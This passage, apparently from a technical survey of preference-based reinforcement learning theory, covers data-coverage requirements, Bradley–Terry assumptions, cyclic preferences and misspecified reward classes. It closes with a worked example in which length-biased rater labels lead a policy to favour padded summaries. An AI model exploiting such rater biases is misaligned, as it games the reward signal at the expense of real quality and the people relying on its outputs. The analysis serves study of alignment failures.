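Results differ on whether the data must cover complete responses or only individual steps. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues under which preference learning needs coverage of whole sequences of actions. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that needs coverage only of individual state-action pairs. This weaker requirement doesn't necessarily help with language models, because if the state is all the text so far, the last state and action together are the complete response, and the two requirements coincide.

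The guarantees also depend on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a reward function can represent people's preferences. No reward function can do so when preferences go in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For such cases, Huang and colleagues aim for the policy that has the best result against its toughest opponent. Their Theorem 7.1 gives two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, with no probability ratio above 2. Even so, every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on one of the two, however large the dataset.

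### When the reward is outside the set or the labels are biased

The bounds for DPO+SFT, χ²PO and PEPO all assume that the labels follow the reward that developers care about and that the model class can represent it or its optimal policy. If the class can't, the shortfall includes an extra error that more data may not remove. A worst-case guarantee over a set of rewards similarly depends on the set containing the true reward, since a policy that does well under every reward in the set can still do badly under one outside it.

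If the labels are biased, the guarantee doesn't apply to actual quality, even when the reward class is rich and coverage is perfect. Suppose a concise summary has quality 1 and a padded one 0.5, but raters like length and add 1 to the padded summary's score. The labels then follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 1 and 1.5. Every assumption about the data holds, but the "true reward" in the theorem is the raters' biased reward.

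With few comparisons, a cautious method might stay near the reference policy and write the padded summary only half the time. As the dataset grows, the uncertainty shrinks, and the lower confidence bounds approach 1 for the concise summary and 1.5 for the padded one. With a small enough KL penalty, the policy then almost always writes the padded summary, and its average quality is nearly 0.5 lower than if it always wrote the concise one.
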